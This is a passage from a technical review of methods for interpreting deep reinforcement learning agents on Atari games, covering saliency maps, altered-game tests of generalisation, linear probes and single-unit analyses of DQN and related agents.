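Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of whole games, but they used agents trained with A3C, not DQN. A3C is an actor-critic method, in which the network outputs a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate of the state value (the critic). The agents received one frame at a time and had an LSTM layer, which carries information over from earlier frames. The findings may therefore not hold for DQN.

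In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But in the saliency maps, while the agent lined up the shot, saliency was high on its own paddle and low even on the ball. The researchers concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this particular opponent.

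The agent's memory makes this less certain. The method blurs only the current frame, and the LSTM may already hold the ball's position and direction from earlier frames, so the ball could be essential to the shot and still have low saliency. Greydanus and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the ball moves predictably and so needs little attention in each frame. Changing the opponent's behaviour would better test whether the agent depends on it.

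In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that the agent targeted individual aliens rather than firing indiscriminately at dense groups. In Breakout, the critic's saliency on the left side of the wall appeared suddenly when tunnelling began and lasted until the tunnel was finished. Several Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly seemed to use the emptied corridors to work out where they were, and their maps showed little saliency on the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, where they found a problem that was real even if the maps were inaccurate: the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

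The best evidence for the method comes from a test in which Greydanus and colleagues knew which pixels should matter. They added a few "hint" pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong agent was most likely to take. They trained one set of agents to copy the strong agent's choices with these hints available, and trained a control set the same way but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps, however, differed clearly in all three games.

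The method can therefore detect that a network relies on a small cue even when its behaviour doesn't reveal this. But this was an easy case, because the hint contained the whole answer and sat apart from everything else on the screen. A real shortcut may involve the same ball and paddle that a sound strategy would use, in which case a map of locations can't distinguish the shortcut from the sound strategy.

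Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-using agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-using agent | 15 | 8 |
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

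With the maps, 21 of the 31 students also identified the hint pixels as the hint-using agent's main source of information, but eight still picked the wrong agent. All the students watched the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched those videos twice, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the agents a second time.

### Changing the game to check the claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, all in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence. They give Zahavy and colleagues' caption about the diver "misunderstood as an enemy" as an example of an unfalsifiable claim, because it's unclear what observation could refute a "misunderstanding".

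In "Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen recommend that researchers state what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and how it should therefore behave, then change the game to see whether it behaves that way. They ran such tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Their agents had DQN's convolutional design but were trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, rather than Q-learning.

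The first experiment tested the popular idea that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, a tunnel should remain about equally salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Mirroring the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, also changed the saliency pattern.

The original map could still be an accurate picture of how the network responds to that particular tunnel, but it isn't enough to conclude that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The fully connected layer has separate weights for every position, so an agent that always digs on one side may have learned nothing about tunnels elsewhere.

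In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the pattern of the score's saliency over time changed little. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

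Altering the score digits affects play, which suggests, as the DQN maps do, that agents use them. But the strength of the saliency poorly predicted how much a given alteration would affect play.

Finally, enemies in Amidar seemed in the videos to become more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found no substantial correlation between distance and saliency, except that one of the five enemies had a coefficient of −0.275, which is very unlikely to be chance in that many frames. (Another, printed as −0.298, is probably a misprint for −0.030, the value that fits its significance level.) When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, all five coefficients were between −0.07 and 0.04. Distance therefore had little or no effect on saliency.

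Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers can use saliency maps to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Their three cases involve two games and arbitrarily chosen agents, so they don't show how often such hypotheses fail.

### Checking the maps against the network

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues' approach still depends on people inspecting the maps. They wanted a test that a computer could run over thousands of screens. They applied it to DQN agents on two games that DQN plays very well, Breakout and Space Invaders, and two that it plays badly, Pac-Man and Frostbite. They compared five methods that disturb the input, including the blurring method and a simpler one that covers each patch with a plain square.

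They first checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals on 1,000 states per game. A faithful map should change a lot, because a network with random weights can no longer play well. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that some popular saliency methods fail this check.

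The blurring method depended only weakly on the output layer's weights, compared with the plain squares. The formula may explain why. Blurring a patch changes the last hidden layer's activations by a list of amounts, Δh, and each Q-value then changes by a weighted sum of these. If the weights are random, summing the squares of the Q-value changes over several actions gives a number roughly proportional to the squared length of Δh. The map therefore mostly shows how much each patch disturbs the hidden layer, and replacing the output weights makes little difference. Huber and colleagues tried one variant that addresses this by scoring only the chosen action, and another that covers the patches with black instead of blurring them.

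A method can pass this check and still highlight the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues also used an insertion test. They hid the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded the output for the action the agent had originally chosen. If the map is good, that output should recover early. They ran the test with the screen hidden by black and by random noise, because earlier research had found that this choice affects the result.

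They also tested separately how well the maps capture the state value and the choice of action, which a single Q-value combines. They measured the Q-value for the state value, and the action's advantage, which leaves out the part that all actions share, for the choice of action. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two tests, so it makes little sense to call one method the most faithful for DQN without specifying whether it is faithful to the state value or to the choice of action.

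The insertion test includes screens with only a few scattered pixels showing, which are unlike anything in training, so the network's output on them may mean little. Huber and colleagues also used the test to choose each method's settings, from 4,918 combinations, and then compared the methods with the same test. This is fairer than tuning the maps until they look good, but it favours maps that suit this kind of test.

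### Gradients on a known machine

None of these tests compares a map with a known account of how the network works. In June 2026, Maier and colleagues published a differentiable Atari console that makes such a comparison possible for a system that researchers already understand. It computes every step exactly as the original console does, and both of their versions reproduced the memory and screens of all 64 games they tried. They also defined substitute gradients for steps where the original jumps between whole numbers and has no useful gradient.

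So far they have reported one demonstration, on Space Invaders. They computed how the screen changes in response to the joystick, which moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which can't change by a tiny amount. A saliency map based on that gradient would have wrongly suggested that the joystick has no effect.

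Maier and colleagues then let the position vary smoothly. If a one-pixel object moves from column 40 to 40.2, the program can draw it with 80% brightness in column 40 and 20% in column 41, which gives both pixels a gradient. With this change, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the edges of the cannon that move. The reverse calculation also recovered the controls, giving the cannon's movement to the right a gradient of +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down".

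The demonstration shows that a gradient map can be completely blank for an input that affects the output. The fix worked because the researchers knew where the jump was. They don't claim to have ranked saliency methods or explained a learned agent, so we can't tell from their work which of the methods above is most reliable on DQN. DQN has no whole-number steps, but a rectifier that is off blocks gradients in a similar way.

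### Attention modules

Some researchers add an attention module to the network before training instead of explaining the network afterwards. The module computes a weight for each position in a convolutional layer and multiplies the activations there by that weight. The weights then serve as a saliency map that requires no extra computation.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, put such a module between DQN's convolutional and fully connected layers, though they trained the agents with PPO rather than Q-learning. They also designed a version with smaller input patches, which gives sharper maps. These are their average scores over five training runs per game:

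| Game | No module | Module added to DQN's layers | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The module did not clearly harm play, and the large gain in Space Invaders is well within the variation between games and runs. But its maps are coarse, because each position in DQN's third convolutional layer covers a patch of 36 by 36 pixels. The sharper version produced more readable maps, including one in Seaquest where attention concentrated around the oxygen bar as oxygen ran low. However, the network usually played worse with this version.

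Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. No design was clearly best. They write that all of them did better than chance, but on one of their measures, where chance is zero, the sharper version averaged −0.14 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.23 in Space Invaders. A poor match doesn't make a map wrong, because an agent need not use the same parts of the screen as a person.

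*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) addresses a different problem, that attention maps often appear in the wrong place. In DQN, for example, the third layer has seven positions across. Stretching them over 84 pixels puts the centre of the leftmost one at pixel 6, but the patch it covers runs from 0 to 36, with its centre at 18, so the map is off by 12 pixels there. To fix this, Pham and Cangelosi start with convolutions whose patches don't overlap, apply attention, and only then use ordinary overlapping layers.

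They built this into a version of Rainbow and trained it on 57 games for 50 million frames each. They report that the maps were clear and accurate in every game, and that the scores were comparable to those of an ordinary network with attention. However, they judged the maps by eye, and they describe their claim about interpretability as intuitive.

Even when the mask is sharp and falls on the right object, the agent may also rely on other parts of the image. The module can give a position a weight of 0.1, and later layers can multiply the result by 10, which cancels the reduction. Pham and Cangelosi could check this by covering everything outside the bright areas and counting how often the agent still picks the same action.

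## Experiments that change the game

Covering part of the screen gives the agent a picture that no real game would produce. Researchers can also change the game by moving, recolouring or removing an object, then let a trained agent play it without retraining. If the hidden layers represent the ball as a ball, the agent should still return it when its colour changes. If they represent cars as things to avoid, the agent should have no trouble crossing a road where all the cars have stopped.

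### What a fall in score can show

In Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball. Let *b* be the height of the ball, *e* the height of the opponent's paddle and *p* the height of the agent's own paddle, and suppose the network favours "up" over "down" by

D = λb + (1 − λ)e − p

where λ is the weight it puts on the ball. In ordinary play *b* and *e* are nearly equal. If both are 60 and *p* is 50, D is 10 for every λ, and the agent correctly moves up. Now suppose a researcher holds the opponent still at 20. With λ at 1, D is still 10, but with λ at 0.5 it is −10, so the agent moves away from the ball.

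The lower score would show that the policy depended on the opponent's position. The last hidden layer might still encode the ball's position exactly, even if the output weights rely on the opponent's. Testing this requires a probe, a small model trained to predict the ball's position from the activations. The score also doesn't show which layer failed. A new colour may stop the first filters from detecting an object, whereas a new position may leave the filters working but disrupt the fully connected layer, whose weights are position-specific.

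The size of a fall in score is also hard to interpret, because one wrong move can take the agent to a screen unlike any in its training, where its next move is likely to be worse. A small misreading can therefore ruin a whole episode. A steady score is ambiguous, since the network may recognise the altered object or may never have used it.

An agent may score lower just because the altered game is harder. To rule this out, researchers can train a new agent on the altered game, ask people to play it, or choose a change that makes the game easier.

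### Other modes of the same games

Many Atari cartridges came with alternative game modes. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used them to test DQN in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained it for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then measured its average score in nine other modes. In the default modes, it scored 31.4 in Freeway, 9,034 in Hero, 72.5 in Breakout and 699 in Space Invaders.

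They also trained a second set of agents with two kinds of regularisation at once, to discourage the networks from fitting their training data too closely. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, here 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the last hidden layer, so that the network can't rely on a few of them. L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Finally, they fine-tuned the regularised agents by training them for another 50 million frames in the new mode.

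| Game and mode | Default agent | With regularisation | Regularised, then fine-tuned | New agent, 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and denser traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, same with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Hero, from level 5 | 82 | 117 | 4,105 | 1,425 |
| Hero, from level 10 | 34 | 30 | 211 | 326 |
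| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43 | 31 | 96 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 1,034 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, same with wider ship | 140 | 146 | 920 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 179 | 290 | 583 | 518 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up the screen through traffic. In a version where some cars changed speed, an agent trained on the default game scored half as much as one newly trained on that version, so difficulty doesn't explain the lower score. In a version with denser traffic, newly trained agents also did badly, but repeating the single best action throughout the game scored 5.0, compared with 0.2 for the agent trained on the default game.

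Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. Its score in the denser traffic rose and then fell, while its score in the default mode kept improving. This is the usual sign of overfitting, where a network keeps adapting to its training data but gets worse on other data. The pattern was less clear in the other games.

Regularisation alone helped only modestly, but it made fine-tuning far more effective in some modes. In Hero from level 5, for example, fine-tuning an agent trained without regularisation gave only 497 points. The comparison with new agents favours fine-tuning because the fine-tuned agents had played 100 million frames in total. The fine-tuned agents scored higher than new agents with the same total in six of the nine modes, but lower in both Hero modes.

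A further experiment gives some idea of which layers carry over. Farebrother and colleagues copied only the three convolutional layers from a regularised agent, gave the other layers random weights, and trained the whole network in the new mode. In Space Invaders with moving shields, this scored 998 points, close to the 1,034 from copying every layer and well above the 754 from starting afresh. The convolutional layers had evidently learned something reusable, although the later training changed them too. In the densest Freeway traffic, the same procedure scored only 0.7. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that copying the whole network is consistently better, but in Hero from level 10, copying the whole network scored 211 and copying only the convolutional layers scored 455.

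### One detail at a time

A new game mode often changes several things at once. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the maze game Amidar so that they could change one detail without changing the rest. The player earns points by travelling along each segment of the maze for the first time while avoiding five enemies. Their agent was a DQN with three later additions: the dueling design, the double-Q target and prioritized replay.

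In their opening example, they marked one segment as already travelled before the game began. The agent therefore started slightly closer to finishing the level, but it earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. They then ran larger tests in which they randomly filled in one to four segments, added a segment, moved the player's starting point, removed enemies, or shifted one enemy along its path. Filled segments and new starting points hurt performance most. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing any segments.

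The agent can't have seen these exact screens in training, because no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to them. Witty and colleagues argue that this makes the screens a better test than ones from another player's game, which the agent may have seen while exploring.

New agents trained on each altered version scored 94% of the original agent's normal reward with an added segment, 90% with random starting points, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. The same design can cope with these changes if training includes them. With enemies removed, the new agent reached only 14%. This is odd because the game should be easier without enemies, so the result is a poor guide to what was achievable.

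Witty and colleagues measured how far each altered state's activations in the last hidden layer lay from those of the training states. The changes that harmed performance most produced the greatest distances. This suggests that the network represented the altered screens as new, though a person would consider them nearly the same as the originals. It also overestimated their value. Distances in this layer depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit, so the result would be firmer if it held after rescaling.

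Moving an object can lower an agent's score even when the game's physics stay the same. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an A3C agent on a version of Breakout and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. The agent averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 when its input also included labels for the objects. Their own system, which receives a list of objects and learns cause-and-effect rules for planning, scored 41.4.

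Kansky and colleagues don't give A3C's score on the unaltered game, so we can't tell how far it fell. They trained A3C for only 200,000 frames, and in a related experiment it didn't learn reliably. Only the variant with the raised paddle leaves the task nearly unchanged. The others require new tactics, such as aiming around a wall in the middle of the screen or juggling three balls.

### Simplified games and human players

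In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the largest study of this kind, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues focus on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They can't edit the games' original code, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory as the game runs. For example, to make Pong's opponent "lazy", it keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball is moving towards the agent. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of 33 games, and the main experiment uses about 30 of them across 17 games.

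Blüml and colleagues tested DQN and three variants: C51, which predicts a distribution of returns; Munchausen DQN, which adds a term to the reward to stabilise training; and i-DQN, which learns several successive updates at once. They also tested PPO and IMPALA, which train a policy directly, and several PPO agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with some randomness in the controls. The table gives scores before and after some of the changes, averaged over the middle half of the episodes.

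| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
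| Pong | Lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | Mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

To compare games with different scoring scales, Blüml and colleagues subtract random play's score from the agent's score in each version of a game, then express the change in this margin as a percentage of the original margin. If random play scores −20.4 in both versions of Pong, DQN's margin falls from 39.4 to 5.4, a change of −86%.

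Pong fits the toy formula well, since the agent plays badly once the opponent stops tracking the ball. Blüml and colleagues note that saliency maps of a PPO agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. The extent of the agent's reliance on the opponent became clear only when the game was altered.

Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels barely changes the task, yet DQN lost almost nine tenths of its score. The shift is less than two pixels in the network's 84-pixel-wide input. Some states with different shields were close neighbours on Mnih and colleagues' map, but the network evidently doesn't ignore shields in general.

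Some changes did not lower DQN's score. Colouring all of Breakout's bricks red left its score about the same, and holding the flying enemies still in Star Gunner raised its score in that game from 59,269 to 235,031.

To check that the altered games were no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of them. The paper gives the number of players as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its altered version for another 15. The players' scores rose in 13 of the altered games, 11 of them by a lot. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaces the maze. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its margin in 10 of the 15 games.

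The comparison shows that people can handle the changes, but it favors them over the agents. The players could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed. The players also always played the altered game last, when they had the most practice. As near-beginners, they had more room to improve than an agent that already played the original well.

DQN converts the screen to grey, so recolouring an object can make it blend into its background for the network, even if it remains obvious to a person who sees the game in colour. To rule this out, researchers would have to check the brightness of the new colours in the converted image.

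The lower scores in Kangaroo and Seaquest may have little to do with perception, because removing the enemies also removes the points for hitting them. In Kangaroo, the agent can then score only by collecting fruit and reaching the young kangaroo, and in Seaquest only by rescuing divers. Blüml and colleagues say that Kangaroo agents prefer fighting enemies to reaching the young kangaroo, and Zahavy and colleagues' Seaquest agent never learned what divers are for. An agent that has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended could score almost nothing even if its hidden layers encoded every object on the screen perfectly.

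Recolouring the player in Boxing hardly affected the object-based agents. The score of one that received cut-outs of the objects fell from 94 to 80. But all of these agents scored much lower in most games where the rules or movements changed. They are given the objects as input, so a failure to pick out objects can't explain the drop. A similar drop in DQN's score therefore doesn't show that DQN has no representation of objects.

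Blüml and colleagues attribute IMPALA's relative success to its larger network and its training method, but they can't separate the two. They write in the main text that PPO used DQN's convolutional design, but describe an IMPALA-style one in the appendix, so it isn't clear what the comparison between PPO and IMPALA holds constant.

An average over such a mixed list also hides what each change tests. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats a new map, a new mode and a new game as separate tests of generalisation. *JAXtari* (2026) may allow cleaner changes in future studies because it rewrites the games' code from scratch, so researchers can edit the rules directly. Its claim that agents often fail completely on trivially simplified games comes from the earlier studies.

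### Was the agent ever asked to generalise?

One can object that all these tests are unfair. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observes that researchers commonly train and evaluate agents in a single fixed environment. DQN's loss contains only transitions from the replay memory, so training puts no direct constraint on its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the correct value of D in the Pong formula is b − p. The network's error is then (1 − λ)(e − b), and its average squared error is

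(1 − λ)² × average of (e − b)²

In ordinary Pong, *e* is almost equal to *b*, so the error is close to zero whatever λ is. Relying on the opponent is therefore not a mistake by the standard used in training. People, by contrast, bring a lifetime of experience with balls, traffic and other games.

This is a good reason not to treat the falls as a defect of the learning algorithm, but they still show what the trained network's policy depends on, whether or not the test was fair. Blüml and colleagues also have a reason to hold DQN to this standard, because Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2015 that agents must use their representations to "generalize past experience to new situations". High scores on the original games can't show that DQN does this.

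Training favours relying on the ball alone (λ = 1) once the games are varied so that the opponent sometimes moves independently of the ball. If the squared gap between the two averages 400, a network with λ = 0.5 has an average squared error of 100, and only λ = 1 brings the error to zero.

Even a little variety in training helps an agent cope with altered games. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, their Amidar agent earned nearly twice as much reward on all five kinds of altered game. Training for longer on the standard game slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with changes. Performance on altered games also depends on which version the agent trains on. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that an agent trained on one variant of *Breakout* reached 97% of the score of an agent trained specifically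 for a second variant, but less than 1% of the specialist's score on a third.

Varied training levels, however, remove a shortcut only if they make it fail. If a program generates thousands of levels but always puts the goal at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right does as well as one that looks for the goal. Blüml and colleagues point out that generated levels haven't prevented agents from learning the wrong thing. An agent trained on varied games is also a different network from the 2015 DQN, with different weights and perhaps different hidden units, so its success wouldn't show that the original represented the ball.

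## Measurements on the hidden units: probes, single units and rank

Researchers can test more directly whether a network represents the ball by trying to predict the ball's position from the network's activations. They can check the predictions on thousands of screens because the game's memory holds the true position.

### Linear probes

The usual tool is a linear probe, which makes its predictions from weighted sums of the activations. To train one, the researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the network on many screens, and records the activations together with the true value of a game variable. For every value *k* that the variable can take, the probe computes a score

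z_k = u_k · h + c_k

where h is the representation, and the weights u_k and the constant c_k belong to the probe. It predicts the value with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's own numbers, and the researcher then tests it on new screens.

With these weighted sums, the probe can read a position from a single unit. If the unit's activation equals the position, the probe can use the weight u_k = k and the constant c_k = −k²/2 for each position k. For an activation of 3, the scores for positions 2, 3 and 4 are then 4, 4.5 and 4, so the probe predicts 3. The probe can also combine many units, which matters because training may spread one fact over the whole layer.

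A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the variable from the layer, but the variable may still have no effect on any Q-value. A probe can also fail when the layer does contain the information. Suppose two units have the activations (0, 0) or (1, 1) when a diver is aboard, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when not. Together the activations determine whether a diver is aboard, but no weighted sum separates the two cases. A probe with its own hidden layer could separate them. However, a powerful enough probe could also compute the answer from the raw pixels, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had done any of the computation.

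Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a large set of such tests. They used commented source code to find which bytes of the console's memory hold which variables, and labelled 308 variables in 22 games, including the ball's coordinates, the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the presence of each Breakout brick. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames, tested it on 10,000 others, and excluded variables that hardly varied.

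Anand and colleagues compared several encoders, networks that each turned a screen into a list of 256 numbers. All used a convolutional design adapted from the 2013 DQN, but received one full-size frame instead of a stack of four small ones. Only one encoder was trained by reinforcement learning, and it used PPO, not Q-learning, so they did not probe a trained DQN.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of a probe's predictions of some value that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

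F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a diver is aboard on 160 screens, and a probe predicts "diver aboard" on 100 screens and is right on 80 of them, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. The table gives averages over the 22 games, measured on screens from a PPO agent's play.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | – | 0.11 |
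| Untrained network | nothing | 0.38 |
| PPO agent | reward | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder | compressing and redrawing the screen | 0.38 |
| Pixel prediction | drawing the next screen | 0.54 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | recognising the representation of a later screen | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM (Anand and colleagues' own method) | matching patches of successive screens | 0.62 |
| Supervised network | the labels themselves | 0.78 |

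Probes do surprisingly well on the untrained network. Its random filters keep much of the picture's layout, so a probe can find large objects and fixed displays. Probes averaged 0.44 for scores, clocks, lives and similar displays, but only 0.13 for the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles. An average of 0.38 from a trained network would therefore not be evidence of learning.

The PPO agent's probe scores were lower than the untrained network's in 20 of the 22 games, equal in one, and higher only in Tennis. In Montezuma's Revenge, the PPO agent scored 0.07 and the untrained network scored 0.68. PPO agents with this much training earned no points in that game, so training never rewarded the network for retaining the room number or the enemies' positions.

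The probe's score of only 0.09 on Pong is harder to explain, because a PPO agent with the same training averaged 21 points, the maximum, which is impossible without information about the ball. Perhaps the network kept only the difference between the ball's height and the paddle's. A ball at 60 with the paddle at 50 and a ball at 30 with the paddle at 20 both give a difference of 10. Moving up is right in both cases, but no probe can recover the ball's height from the difference alone. The scoring also counts a guess one pixel off as just as wrong as a guess a hundred pixels off.

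Anand and colleagues call the PPO results preliminary and ask for tests on other policies and models. The obvious experiment for DQN is to run the same probes on its 512 hidden units and on those of an untrained copy, adding probes for relations such as "ball above paddle".

### Switching units off

To learn whether a network uses what its units encode, researchers have to change the activations. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this in *How Do You Act?*. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, to train agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, to swing the pole up before balancing it, or to swing up a pendulum without a cart. They then forced blocks of units in the policy network to zero.

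The effect depended on the task. Switching off 30% of the units in the first hidden layer did not affect the agent that only balanced a pole, but usually harmed the two that had to swing something up. Switching off the same proportion of the second layer nearly always ruined performance on both cart tasks, while the pendulum agent often coped. Some agents scored higher with units missing. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. This is a guess, because there were only three tasks, each with a separately trained network, and the tasks differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

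Forcing a unit to zero is also a crude test because it removes the unit's average contribution along with its information about the state. For example, if a unit's activation always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 and its weight to "left" is 2, zeroing it lowers the value of "left" by about 10. This could make the policy much worse, although the unit carries almost no information. Fixing the unit at its average of 5 would change the value by at most 0.2, so the average is a better choice for removing a unit's information.

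### Pictures that excite a unit

Another approach is to ask what input a single unit responds to most. The researcher starts with a stack of random noise and changes the pixels, step by step, in the direction that raises the unit's activation:

x ← x + η ∇h_i(x)

Here x is the input, h_i the activation of unit *i* and η a step size. Saliency maps use the same kind of gradient, but here the researcher follows it for many steps. For a unit that computes max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂), with both pixels between 0 and 1, the procedure makes the first pixel white and the second black, which is a fair picture of what the unit detects.

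Units in deeper layers can have several triggers. For example, a unit that computes |x₁ − x₂|, which takes two rectifiers and a sum, responds fully to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A search for the input that maximizes its response leads to (1, 0) if it starts from (0.6, 0.4) and to (0, 1) if it starts from (0.4, 0.6), so a researcher who makes only one picture this way sees only one of the two triggers.

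Such, Madhavan and colleagues made pictures like these for DQN in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their zoo is a public collection of agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs for each game. All the agents use the convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN. Besides DQN, the algorithms are its descendants Rainbow and Ape-X, the actor-critic methods A2C and IMPALA, and two evolutionary methods, which change the weights at random and keep the changes that work.

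In Seaquest, the pictures for DQN's first layer looked like edge detectors, and those for the third layer suggested particular styles of object and things that blink. In Pong, the third-layer pictures contained vertical lines and small ball-like blobs, though Such and colleagues warn that these resemblances need further checking. The pictures for DQN's output units, which should show positions the network scores as very good or very bad, weren't interpretable. For one Rainbow output, the picture looked something like a submarine and a seabed.

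The best-supported case of a unit with a clear meaning comes from Ape-X. While watching a video of the activations, Such and colleagues noticed a unit in the third layer that seemed to follow the submarine in Seaquest. They then searched the agent's play for the patches of screen that activated the unit most, and found submarines in them. This check could have failed, so it is more convincing than a synthetic picture alone. But the strongest responses can't show whether the unit responds weakly or not at all to submarines elsewhere, and nobody switched the unit off to test the effect on play. Such and colleagues found no similarly specialised unit in the evolutionary agents, whose activations looked more spread out.

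The same search also found simpler units in a Rainbow agent. One first-layer filter always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, probably because it detected a fixed edge there, and later layers may use it as a landmark. Another responded to blinking. In Seaquest, both the oxygen meter and the submarine blink when oxygen runs low, so a researcher could easily have mistaken this filter for an oxygen detector.

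Such and colleagues also found that in the gradient-trained networks, including DQN, first-layer weights were larger for the newest frame than for the three older ones, while the evolutionary networks showed no such pattern. Ranking the games by how much weight DQN gives the older frames roughly reproduced an earlier list of games in which DQN relies on memory, with three of the top four in common. In Seaquest, A2C and both evolutionary methods settled on diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out, while DQN and its relatives used more elaborate strategies. The choice of algorithm therefore affects both the units and how the agent plays, even with the same convolutional layers, so the findings about the submarine unit and the PPO probe scores may not hold for DQN.

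### Matching units to logical formulas

When people interpret units by looking at pictures, they must decide for themselves what to call each one. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automated that step for DQN agents on two small tasks without pixel input, Blackjack and LunarLander. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft, and the network receives eight numbers, including the lander's height, speed and angle, and whether each leg touches the ground.

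Their method first cuts each continuous variable into a few ranges. It picks the cut points where the agent's state value changes most, so the ranges reflect distinctions that matter to the agent. In LunarLander, each variable has four ranges, and a statement such as "height above 1.37" becomes a basic concept. A search then combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and looks for the formula that is true in the same states in which the unit is active. The measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity:

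J = (states where both hold) / (states where at least one holds)

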